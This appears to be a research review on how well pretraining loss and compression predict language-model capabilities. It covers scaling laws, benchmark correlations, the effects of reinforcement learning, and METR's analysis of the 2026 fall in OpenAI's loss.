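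Random data have an epiplexity close to zero because the loss never falls, and so do very simple data, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. One rule produced a regular pattern that the models learned almost immediately, and another produced apparent noise from which they learned nothing. With a third rule, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more of the structure, and the epiplexity was high.

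A chess experiment is more directly relevant to using loss as a yardstick. The team trained models on records of games, putting either the moves or the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but working out the moves from the position is hard. Models trained with the position first ended with a higher loss but had learned more, by the epiplexity estimate. The team also found that some reorderings of data improve performance on unfamiliar tasks even though they raise the training loss. A fixed test text would avoid comparing losses on different data, but the results still show that the loss at the end of training isn't the same as the amount learned.

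Epiplexity is still a poor candidate for a limit. Finzi and colleagues designed it for choosing training data, and they warn that it doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. The simple estimate isn't a strict upper bound on the quantity they define. Their more rigorous method, in which one model learns from text generated by another, typically takes two to ten times as long. The two methods often rank datasets similarly, but the simple one usually gives a figure several times larger.

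### Asking a model to write the program

The theoretical ideal behind all these codes is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. No procedure can compute it for every file, but a model can look for short programs. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turns this search into a benchmark, in which a model is given a sequence of numbers and tries to write the shortest program that reproduces it.

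One of their examples is a 74-number sequence that includes runs such as 110, 113, 116 and 119. It takes 592 bits uncompressed. gzip can't shorten it, because few of the numbers repeat. Arithmetic coding with a language model's predictions reduces it to 416 bits. A program that describes the runs by their starting points and step sizes takes only 320 bits, and the receiver can run it without a copy of the language model.

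Models at the time did badly on artificial sequences with patterns like these. GPT-4o wrote a correct program in 44.7% of cases and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 33.3%. GPT-4o's correct programs were on average 1.65 times as long as the gzip version of the data. GPT-4o was right more often on Wikipedia text, at 54.2%, but when Yoran and colleagues checked a sample of the two models' correct programs for text, audio and DNA, more than 95% simply contained the data.

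The benchmark deals with both halves of the original objection. gzip can't write programs, so it serves as a baseline to beat, and a model gets no credit for data stored in its parameters unless it can write a short program that produces the data. The benchmark also tests finished models, so in principle it could detect skills from post-training that pretraining loss leaves out. It hadn't done so by the time of the study, in which o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did about as well as GPT-4o.

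The score again leaves out computation. A program may run for up to five seconds, but the size of the model that wrote it and the time spent finding it don't count. Specialized training can also inflate the result. Yoran and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million artificial sequences and the programs behind them. It then solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, more than twice GPT-4o's rate, but none of the sequences taken from Wikipedia text. Its programs for the artificial sequences were about half as long as the gzip version, partly because they used a more compact programming language.

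## How well compression predicts benchmark scores

Public language models that compress new text better usually score higher on benchmarks. The relationship looks very tight across models that range from weak to strong, but it is much looser among models of similar strength. Forecasting the score of a model that hasn't been trained yet adds further error.

### Thirty-one models near one line

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, were the first to document a straight-line relationship across models from many developers. They measured how many bits 31 public base models needed per character of recent text, a unit almost identical to bits per byte for English. They also tested the models on 12 benchmarks in three areas, and matched each area with its own kind of text:

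| Area | Text | Benchmarks | Correlation | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Coding | 98 million characters of GitHub code, mainly Python | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 |
| All three | Average of the three | 12 | −0.93 | 3.1 |

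The typical error is the root-mean-square distance between a model's average score and the line. An error of two points is small, since rewording the prompts can move a benchmark score by that much.

Every model had the same 1,900 tokens of context, so a longer context window gave no advantage. The correlation stopped improving once the text reached about 3 million characters, which suggests that a held-out set as small as OpenAI's could be enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

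The kind of text mattered more. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code, the relationship weakened considerably. On a test where models solve mathematics problems by writing short programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone. Loss on a company's codebase should therefore be a better guide to coding ability than to knowledge of subjects such as biology.

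The researchers left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, which makes the line look tidier. They did so because an analysis of how well the models predicted the benchmark questions suggested that Qwen had trained on some of them. Qwen 72B averaged 58.1 on the mathematics benchmarks, while Jamba 52B, which compressed the papers almost equally well, averaged 42.7. Leaving Qwen out is reasonable if the aim is to study real ability. But someone forecasting benchmark scores has to predict the inflated ones too, and may not know which they are.

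The other choice concerns MMLU, the large multiple-choice benchmark. Huang and colleagues hid the answer options and checked which answer the model rated most likely. With the options visible, as is usual, the correlation was markedly weaker, and the Qwen and Yi models gained nearly 20 points on average. Huang and colleagues suspect these models had been trained on multiple-choice questions. Compression doesn't measure any gain from such training, whether it counts as cheating or as a skill.

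### A curve for code models

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the earlier method to recent models built for programming and found no clear correlation, where the earlier coding comparison had found a linear one. They attributed this to the narrow choice of benchmarks, which only tested Python, and to the way base models format their answers. For example, a base model may complete a function with the comment "TODO" because its training data contain many unfinished functions. This counts as a failure even if the model could have written the code.

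Their remedy, Format Annealing, is a short extra round of training that teaches the expected format without adding much knowledge. It uses 4,995 examples from public sources that the models had probably seen already, rewritten to match the benchmarks. Training stops when fewer than 1% of a model's answers are empty, or after four passes through the examples. On one benchmark, this cut StarCoder2 3B's empty answers from 136 to 1.

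Xuyang and colleagues also built a new test set from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended. It has 3,900 samples and 17.2 million characters in nine languages, with near-duplicates removed. They compared how well the models compressed this code with the models' combined score for writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about programs.

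In the best fit, the logarithm of the score rose linearly as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of −0.956. Equal improvements in compression therefore multiply the score by the same factor. If one improvement takes a model from 20 points to 30, the next of the same size takes it to 45, whereas a straight line would predict 40. The curve must flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100. Over a short range it looks straight, which may be why the earlier study found a line.

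If the relationship is curved, a forecaster who extends a straight line from weak models would underestimate strong ones, which is more dangerous than overestimating them if the score measures a risky skill. The evidence for the curve is good but not conclusive. The curve's typical error was 0.057 and the straight line's was 0.115, but these figures may not be in the same units, because the curve's error applies to the logarithm of the score.

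Xuyang and colleagues don't think compression is accurate enough yet to calculate a model's score. The curve fitted single tasks less well than the combined score, and the database language SQL less well than Python. On one multilingual benchmark, OpenCoder 1.5B beat OpenCoder 8B because it did better in C and C++.

### Why close rivals are hard to rank

A correlation depends on how varied the models are, as well as on how accurate the predictor is. If the errors are independent of the predictions, the formula is:

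*r*² = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted scores and *e* is the typical error. Huang and colleagues compared 19 general-purpose models on knowledge and common sense. The predicted scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points and the error is 1.9, so *r*² is 25 ÷ 28.6, or 0.87, and the correlation has a magnitude of about 0.93. If another group of models had a standard deviation of only 1 point and the same error, *r*² would fall to 0.22 and the correlation to 0.47, even though the predictions would be just as accurate.

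Compression would have been a poor way to rank the six largest of the 19 models, which have 50 to 72 billion parameters. Their average scores all lie between 61.0 and 63.2, and the correlation with compression is only about −0.31. Llama 2 70B compressed the web pages best of the six and DeepSeek 67B worst. A line fitted to all 19 models would put these two models' scores between five and six points apart, but the actual difference was half a point. Six models are too few for a reliable correlation, and some of the benchmarks had little room left for improvement.

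For coding the gaps are larger. These are all the models in the study that needed between 0.25 and 0.27 bits per character of Python:

| Model | Bits per character | Average coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 0.251 | 37.1 |
| StarCoderBase | 0.255 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.256 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.262 | 46.6 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.266 | 38.7 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.268 | 32.7 |

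The highest and lowest scores are 14 points apart, although the models compress Python almost equally well. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek-Coder models were trained on private data resembling the benchmarks, but couldn't check this.

Compression predicts benchmark scores imperfectly partly because the scores are noisy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training a model with 150 million parameters. All seven alternatives to the standard method had lower losses and, as expected, higher average scores. But the model with the lowest loss didn't have the highest score, because a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two points, and individual scores varied too much to reliably show a difference that small.

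The high correlations, including the one Tan and colleagues found across 80 models, are therefore better evidence for using loss to track long-run progress than for using it to decide which of two companies is ahead.

### When the training data stay the same

Loss predicts scores much better when the models have trained on the same text. In a study of multilingual training, *ShapleyLaw* (2026) found correlations of −0.909 to −0.997 between loss and scores on six English tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with different methods for getting more out of a limited supply of text. Plotted against bits per byte, the benchmark results for all the methods and model sizes fell on a single curve.

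Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity-capability correspondence in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They draw on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their pretraining data are the same, even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer.

A plausible reason is that models trained on the same text have learned similar things by the time they reach a given loss, while models trained on different data can have different strengths at the same loss.

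This strongly supports Pachocki's view in the setting where it holds. A shared standard would have to work outside that setting, because companies train on different data and may make much of their progress by changing that data, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest.

### From computing power to a score

Developers would like to know what a model can do before they pay to train it. One approach is to train a series of small models and extrapolate. The forecast then has to pass through several steps:

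1. The amount of computing determines the loss.
2. A lower loss raises the probability of the right answer to a question.
3. That probability has to be compared with the probabilities of the wrong answers.
4. The comparison determines whether the model scores a point.

The usual formula for the first step, known as a scaling law, is:

loss = floor + *A* ÷ parameters^*α* + *B* ÷ tokens^*β*

The researcher estimates the floor, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* from small models and then plugs in the large model's size. Lourie and colleagues showed that this can work with models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after a thorough search for the best training settings. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they found no clear law to fit. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They still warn that small errors compound when someone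 extends the curve to much larger models.

The later steps of the calculation lose more. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed multiple-choice questions through each step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the result at each step tracked the compute used to train the model.

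On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability a model gave to the right answer closely tracked the computing used to train it. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the answer options left only about 40% of questions with a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

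The wrong options are responsible. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and divides the rest equally among three wrong options, it gets the question right. If it gives most of the rest to one wrong option, it gets the question wrong. A larger model can therefore be a better predictor of the right answer and still lose the point:

| Model | Right answer | Likeliest wrong option | Loss on the right answer | Result |
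|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10% | 5% | 2.30 | Correct |
| Larger | 20% | 30% | 1.61 | Incorrect |

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem. When a wrong option gains probability, the model loses a point if that option overtakes the right answer. Otherwise the score stays the same. Gains and losses in probability therefore don't cancel as ordinary measurement errors do. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the main wrong options will change on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the right answer, so prediction may be possible. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of a wrong one could vary by several orders of magnitude.

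Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring how well a model compresses the correct answer. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that this score followed smoother trends than accuracy in models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Average scores over several tasks are also steadier than scores on single tasks. This helps because as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, according to earlier research cited by Lourie and colleagues. But predicting either kind of score is not the same as predicting whether a model can do a particular job.

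### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Scores for some abilities stay near zero as models improve and then start to rise. Researchers first associated these "emergent" abilities with very large models. Sceptics replied that smaller models could have them too, and that the sudden jumps might come from all-or-nothing scoring.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed studying emergent abilities in terms of loss instead of model size. They found that transformers with the same architecture, tokenizer and training text performed equally well on various tasks when they had the same loss, regardless of their size or amount of training. On certain tasks, the ability appeared only once the loss fell below a particular value, whether scoring was gradual or all-or-nothing. Du, Zeng and colleagues also checked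 the idea on Meta's LLaMA models, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

The result partly supports using loss as a yardstick, since it indicates that loss is a better guide than model size to when an ability will appear. But scores from models that haven't reached the threshold don't reveal where it is. Suppose models with losses of 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4 all get 25% on a four-option test, the same as guessing. A forecaster who extends the trend will predict 25% at a loss of 2.2 as well, which will be wrong if the threshold is at 2.3. The threshold also applies only to models that share the same text and tokenizer, so one company's threshold can't simply be used for another company's models.

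### Forecasting with fewer steps

Newer methods try to avoid the weak steps. One uses the worked solutions that come with some benchmarks. A weak model may never solve a problem, but it still assigns a probability to every token of the reference solution. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole solution, which can rise steadily while the model's benchmark score is still zero.

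Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used these probabilities to forecast pass rates, meaning the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. Their formula is:

−log(pass rate) = *E* + *K* × (−log(average probability of the reference solutions))^*κ*

They estimated the constants *E*, *K* and *κ* from models trained with less compute, separately for each number of attempts, and then predicted the result of the model trained with the most. For comparison, they made forecasts from training compute, and from the numbers of parameters and tokens. The constants in those two methods became stable only when the fit included models with at least roughly a hundredth of the target model's compute. With reference solutions, the constants were stable even when the most compute used by any model in the fit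 was a hundred-thousandth of the target's.

The three methods were about equally accurate, despite this apparent advantage. The method with reference solutions did slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many. It also needs the target model's probabilities, or a forecast of them, so it is most useful once a base model exists. The test covered only one family of older models, Pythia, and 128 school mathematics problems.

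A simpler idea is to leave loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute:

−log(accuracy) = *A* ÷ compute^*α*

For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If a model's accuracy is 50% and *α* is 0.2, using ten times as much compute raises accuracy to about 65%, and another tenfold increase raises it to about 76%.

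The team carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute, then used it to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much. In their comparison of methods, the formula's average error was about 2% of the true accuracy, compared with 6% to 7% for methods that first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers and then converted it into accuracy. In a separate test on twelve benchmarks, the formula's average error was 4.7%, and its error on one coding benchmark was 13%.

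The two-stage methods often fitted runs that used less compute well but failed on those that used more, because errors in the predicted loss grew when the second stage converted it into a score. This is a problem with predicting loss in advance more than with loss itself. Measuring a finished base model's loss removes the need to predict it, and the Apple team found that loss and similar measures followed accuracy closely. The formula based on compute also has a weakness, since it holds only for one training method and one mixture of data. When the team trained on ordinary web pages alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance.

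Both of these studies predict the scores of models straight after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) instead estimates the scores developers can reach by post-training a base model. It uses results for about 7,000 versions of open models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below, then fits an S-shaped curve to these near-best scores. It also tests whether the curve still holds for models released in the following months.

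For four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the clearest exception, because newer models kept scoring above the curve. According to the study's estimates, the near-best score for a 13-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

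Some base models scored lower than others with less pretraining compute, while the near-best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Base models came close to those near-best scores on knowledge but fell far below them on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast based on pretraining can therefore work well for one skill and badly for another. Because the study uses compute rather than loss, it can't show how much of the gain in mathematics came from better base models and how much came from better post-training.

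### Low perplexity with a wrong answer

A model can have a very low loss on a text and still get the important part wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones.

The proof uses an earlier result about a broad class of transformers. If two long inputs differ in only a small fraction of their symbols and end with the same symbol, the model's predictions for them are nearly the same. So if a model can confidently copy a string of zeros of any length, changing one zero to a one in a long enough string hardly affects its predictions, and it still writes all zeros, making one mistake.

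That mistake barely affects the average. For example, a model copying a 1,000-digit string might give the correct digit a probability of 99.99% everywhere except at the changed position, where it gives the correct digit only 0.1%. The one bad prediction adds 6.9 nats to the total loss and the other 999 add 0.1 nats altogether, so the average loss is about 0.007 nats per digit and the perplexity is about 1.007. Both are almost perfect even though the copy is wrong, and the average loss can approach zero as the string gets longer.

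The proof assumes that the model always chooses the most likely digit and that no probability reaches zero. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend in a small transformer and a noisier version of it in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

They also showed that a more accurate model can have a higher loss. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%. Its loss is 0.50. Another answers 85% correctly but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is 0.70, because whenever it is wrong, it has given the correct answer a probability of only 1%.

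To see how often this happens in practice, the researchers trained a transformer to work out whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and compared loss and accuracy across the copies. On new strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, the correlation was −0.94, so copies with lower loss nearly always had higher accuracy. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was +0.31, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses.

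Average loss over a large body of text may still be a good guide to ability. The proof shows that misleading strings exist, but not that they are common in ordinary writing or code. It also concerns the mistakes of a single model, whereas a yardstick is used to compare models, and that comparison worked well on familiar lengths. The results on unfamiliar lengths are more worrying, because people often use models for tasks quite different from the held-out text.

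Averaging dilutes individual mistakes in large texts too. Suppose that one token in every thousand depends on a difficult skill, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of them falls by 4.5 nats, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.0045 nats. That is about ten days of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace, so near-complete mastery of the skill would not be visible on the company's chart.

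Loss may be an especially poor predictor of skills that depend on a few distant pieces of information. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found hardly any correlation between loss and how well models use long documents, either in ordinary pretraining or in the extra training on long texts meant to teach that skill.

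## What reinforcement learning adds that pretraining loss does not show

Most of the correlations between loss and benchmark scores come from models tested straight after pretraining. The systems people worry about most are agents, which get much more training and then use a computer to work on long tasks. Pretraining loss describes only the base model, so it can't reflect what the further training and computer use add.

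### How a model improves while its loss stays put

A base model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Its loss measures only how well it predicts programmers, which is a slightly different skill from programming well. If 30% of programmers make a certain error at a certain point, a perfect predictor gives the error a probability of 30%, and its average loss at that point is 0.61 nats. For writing code that works, a probability near zero would be much better. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of the error by making the choices in the model's successful attempts more likely. If that probability drops to 1%, the model writes better code, but its average loss at that point rises to 1.39 nats, because 30% of programmers still make the error.

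Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length. In the earlier example of a 50-step proof, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the proof only 0.5% of the time. If it learns to reread its steps and fix four out of five mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 10% to 2%, and it completes the proof 36% of the time. The base model's loss is the same in both cases. To check its steps, the model has to generate more tokens, which takes more time and computing power.

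Tools make some predictions unnecessary. A base model has to guess what a function returns, but an agent can run the function and see. If a model fixes a bug in 5% of its attempts and can run a reliable test on each one, 30 independent attempts will produce a working fix 79% of the time.

The software around a model can matter as much as its training. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-checked software problems. It solved about 33% of them. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%, using more elaborate software that could, for example, prompt the model separately to isolate a bug and to write tests. A forecaster who knew the model's loss exactly would still not have known which score to expect.

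Open models give an idea of how much post-training alone can add. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, which it had released less than four weeks earlier. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and R1 at 139.7, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a few days apart. The "thinking" version, which reasons at length, scores 144.8, and the version that answers more directly scores 139.0. Both differences are about six points, which Epoch AI estimates is as large as a year's progress among models that don't reason.

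### Seven models in Kaplan's post

Kaplan makes the same point with bigger gaps. He pairs the losses on OpenAI's chart with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, and does the same for three of Anthropic's models. The first two columns of figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, and Faisal reports the same values. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores as a check, with 90% confidence intervals. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

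| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 130 | 130.0 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

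The public scores support Kaplan. They differ from Anthropic's by less than two points for each of the seven models and rank them in the same order. The largest difference is for o3, which Anthropic scores slightly above the top of Epoch AI's interval. The indexes can agree without using the same tests because both estimate a model's ability from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale.

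Ranking the four OpenAI models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, with the other three practically tied. Either index ranks o3 first, o1 second, GPT-4.5 third and GPT-4o last. Of the six possible pairs, loss gets one clearly right (GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o) and two clearly wrong (GPT-4.5 over o3 and over o1). The other three pairs are among the models that loss barely separates, although two of those models are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index.

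A forecast would have been wrong by a similar amount. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI score is 10 points higher. A straight line through these two models predicts 127 for o1 and about 128 for o3, which are 15.5 and 21 points too low. Since reasoning models arrived, the best score on the public index has risen by about 14 points a year, so the error for o3 is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress. Waiting for a new base model would not have helped either, because the loss changed by 0.002 in the eleven months between the releases of GPT-4o and o3.

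The gap widens in later models. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, judging by OpenAI's chart, but its public score is 21 points higher, at 158.7. GPT-5.2 scores 153.3, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4, with little difference in loss.

These comparisons don't isolate reinforcement learning. Newer models also reason for longer during the tests, and their developers have improved the rest of post-training. Kaplan attributes the gains mainly to large-scale reinforcement learning. How much each change contributed hardly matters for judging whether loss is a good yardstick, because loss doesn't reflect the effects of the other changes either.

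### The gains are largest where answers are easy to check

An index built mostly from programming and mathematics might exaggerate what reinforcement learning adds, since companies can easily grade answers in those subjects automatically and so train on them heavily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to this worry. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results.

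Three of the measures had sped up: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best description of all three was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. (For time horizons, the line goes through the logarithm, so a steeper line means faster doubling.)

Time horizons are the closest we have to a general measure of agentic ability, and their growth sped up while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the main change in agents' abilities during 2024 and 2025.

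The fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests the pace didn't change because companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of test. But the benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. If the first explanation is right, loss could be less misleading for skills that companies can't easily train with automatic grading. But one benchmark is weak evidence for that, and most work that people would give to an agent involves tools.

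### Loss speeds up and the scores don't

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. In a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fit two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased internal model appears on the chart, but METR left it out of the fit.

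The series has only 13 models, so the steep part of the line depends on a few points. According to Techkoll, METR estimates that the recent rate is four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend. If the earlier rate was 0.022 a year, the recent rate is between 0.088 and 0.22. Loss would then take three to eight months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the level at which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. The acceleration looks solid, but it would be unwise to predict a date from the slope.

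The horizontal axis shows release dates, so the slope also depends on how long post-training and testing take. If OpenAI got faster at these, two base models finished eight months apart might be released only four months apart. The line between them would then be twice as steep, even though pretraining progress had not sped up. Plotting the date each pretraining run ended would remove this problem.

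If loss drives capability, scores should have started rising faster too. METR found no break at the corresponding time in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI's method in an appendix. In a rough check using Epoch AI's public scores, OpenAI's main model rose from 153.3 in December 2025 (GPT-5.2) to 161.1 in July 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol), or 13.5 points a year, compared with about 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2. That is a modest increase at most, and the intervals around the scores are wide enough that there may be no increase at all.

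But this check covers only the beginning of the fall in loss. GPT-5.5 came out in April with a loss no better than GPT-4.5's, so most of the improvement must have come with later models. Those models' scores are a much better test of Pachocki's theory, and a few months is very little time to establish a new trend. Kinniment and colleagues also say in the title of their post that capabilities are getting harder to measure. An index of tests that the best models nearly always pass could miss a real acceleration.

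#### METR's explanation from output tokens

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered an explanation in a research note on December 5. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token. The researchers think models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens together, and that progress on this can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Both the ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so both would reflect this progress.

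On this account, the balance between better use of tokens and lower loss has shifted over time at OpenAI. For example, if an index rises by 14 points every year, better use of tokens might have contributed 12 of those points in 2025 and lower loss only 2, while each might have contributed 7 in 2026. The improvement in loss would then have accelerated dramatically, even though the index rose at a constant rate.

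The idea works only if the two contributions add up to roughly the same total each year. That could be a coincidence, or it could happen if a company moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, so that pretraining sped up as reinforcement learning slowed down. METR presents the idea only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports and doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's view.

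Evaluators could test METR's explanation by giving all 13 models the same tasks with a strict limit on output tokens, so that each model had to answer almost immediately. If the explanation is right, scores under the limit should follow loss much more closely than the normal scores do, and their trend should bend in early 2026. If there is still no bend, then either the explanation or the loss data is probably wrong.

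#### Two years of pretraining work at once

gw's explanation, that OpenAI fixed its pretraining after two years of trouble and applied a backlog of research all at once, concerns the loss rather than the scores. It fits the dates fairly well. The model code-named Spud arrived close to the bend in METR's chart, and GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, on gw's guess about which model reached the mathematics milestone. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for several increases in scale if the runs overlapped. gw thinks METR made a mistake by leaving this account out of its report.

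This explanation is compatible with METR's and needs something like it, because a sudden improvement in base models should still raise scores unless post-training takes time to catch up. OpenAI had years to learn how to get the most out of base models with a loss of about 0.9, and much less time with the new ones. If that explains the mismatch, scores should rise faster later, perhaps without any further fall in loss. METR's explanation doesn't require this delayed rise.

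#### What Anthropic's curve adds

Anthropic's losses offer a second example, but only the shape of the curve is comparable, since each company measures loss on its own data. The slopes also depend on the tokenizer. One that cuts the same text into 30% more tokens makes every loss, and therefore every yearly fall in loss, about 23% smaller. This factor cancels out in the ratio between a company's later slope and its earlier one.

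In an update to its November post, METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. This fits gw's explanation of a problem specific to OpenAI and makes it less likely that all frontier pretraining suddenly became seven times faster.

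Anthropic's capability scores began rising noticeably faster, unlike OpenAI's. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's graph of the AECI as showing a later trend of 29 points a year. People disagree about the cause, and the answer affects how useful loss is for forecasting capabilities.

In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning made scores on the public index rise faster at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, so nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning training gave Anthropic the same boost later. If so, the largest changes of pace at both companies came from something that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

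dprkay puts more weight on the base model. Anthropic moved from its Opus models to a larger family, Mythos, and dprkay thinks the data fit a substantial jump at that point followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump from a larger model is what Pachocki's theory would predict. The steeper trend afterwards is harder to interpret, because dprkay expects some acceleration from Anthropic using Mythos in its own research. The graph has few points and many possible lines through them, so it can't settle the matter.

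### Forecasting agents from other measures

Forecasters can also predict what agents will do from a model's training compute or release date instead of its loss. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods that each start from one of these two inputs. Two predict a benchmark score directly, and the other four first predict a general measure of capability.

One such measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. It accounts for around 80% of the variation in them. The methods that use these measures have two steps:

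- capability = *c* × (date or log compute) + *d*
- benchmark score = σ(*e* × capability + *f*)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers estimate the values of the other symbols from past models. Because of this shape, a given gain in capability adds more to a score of 50% than to a score of 90%.

To test the methods on the past, the team sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models of their time on six question-answering benchmarks, in percentage points:

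| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

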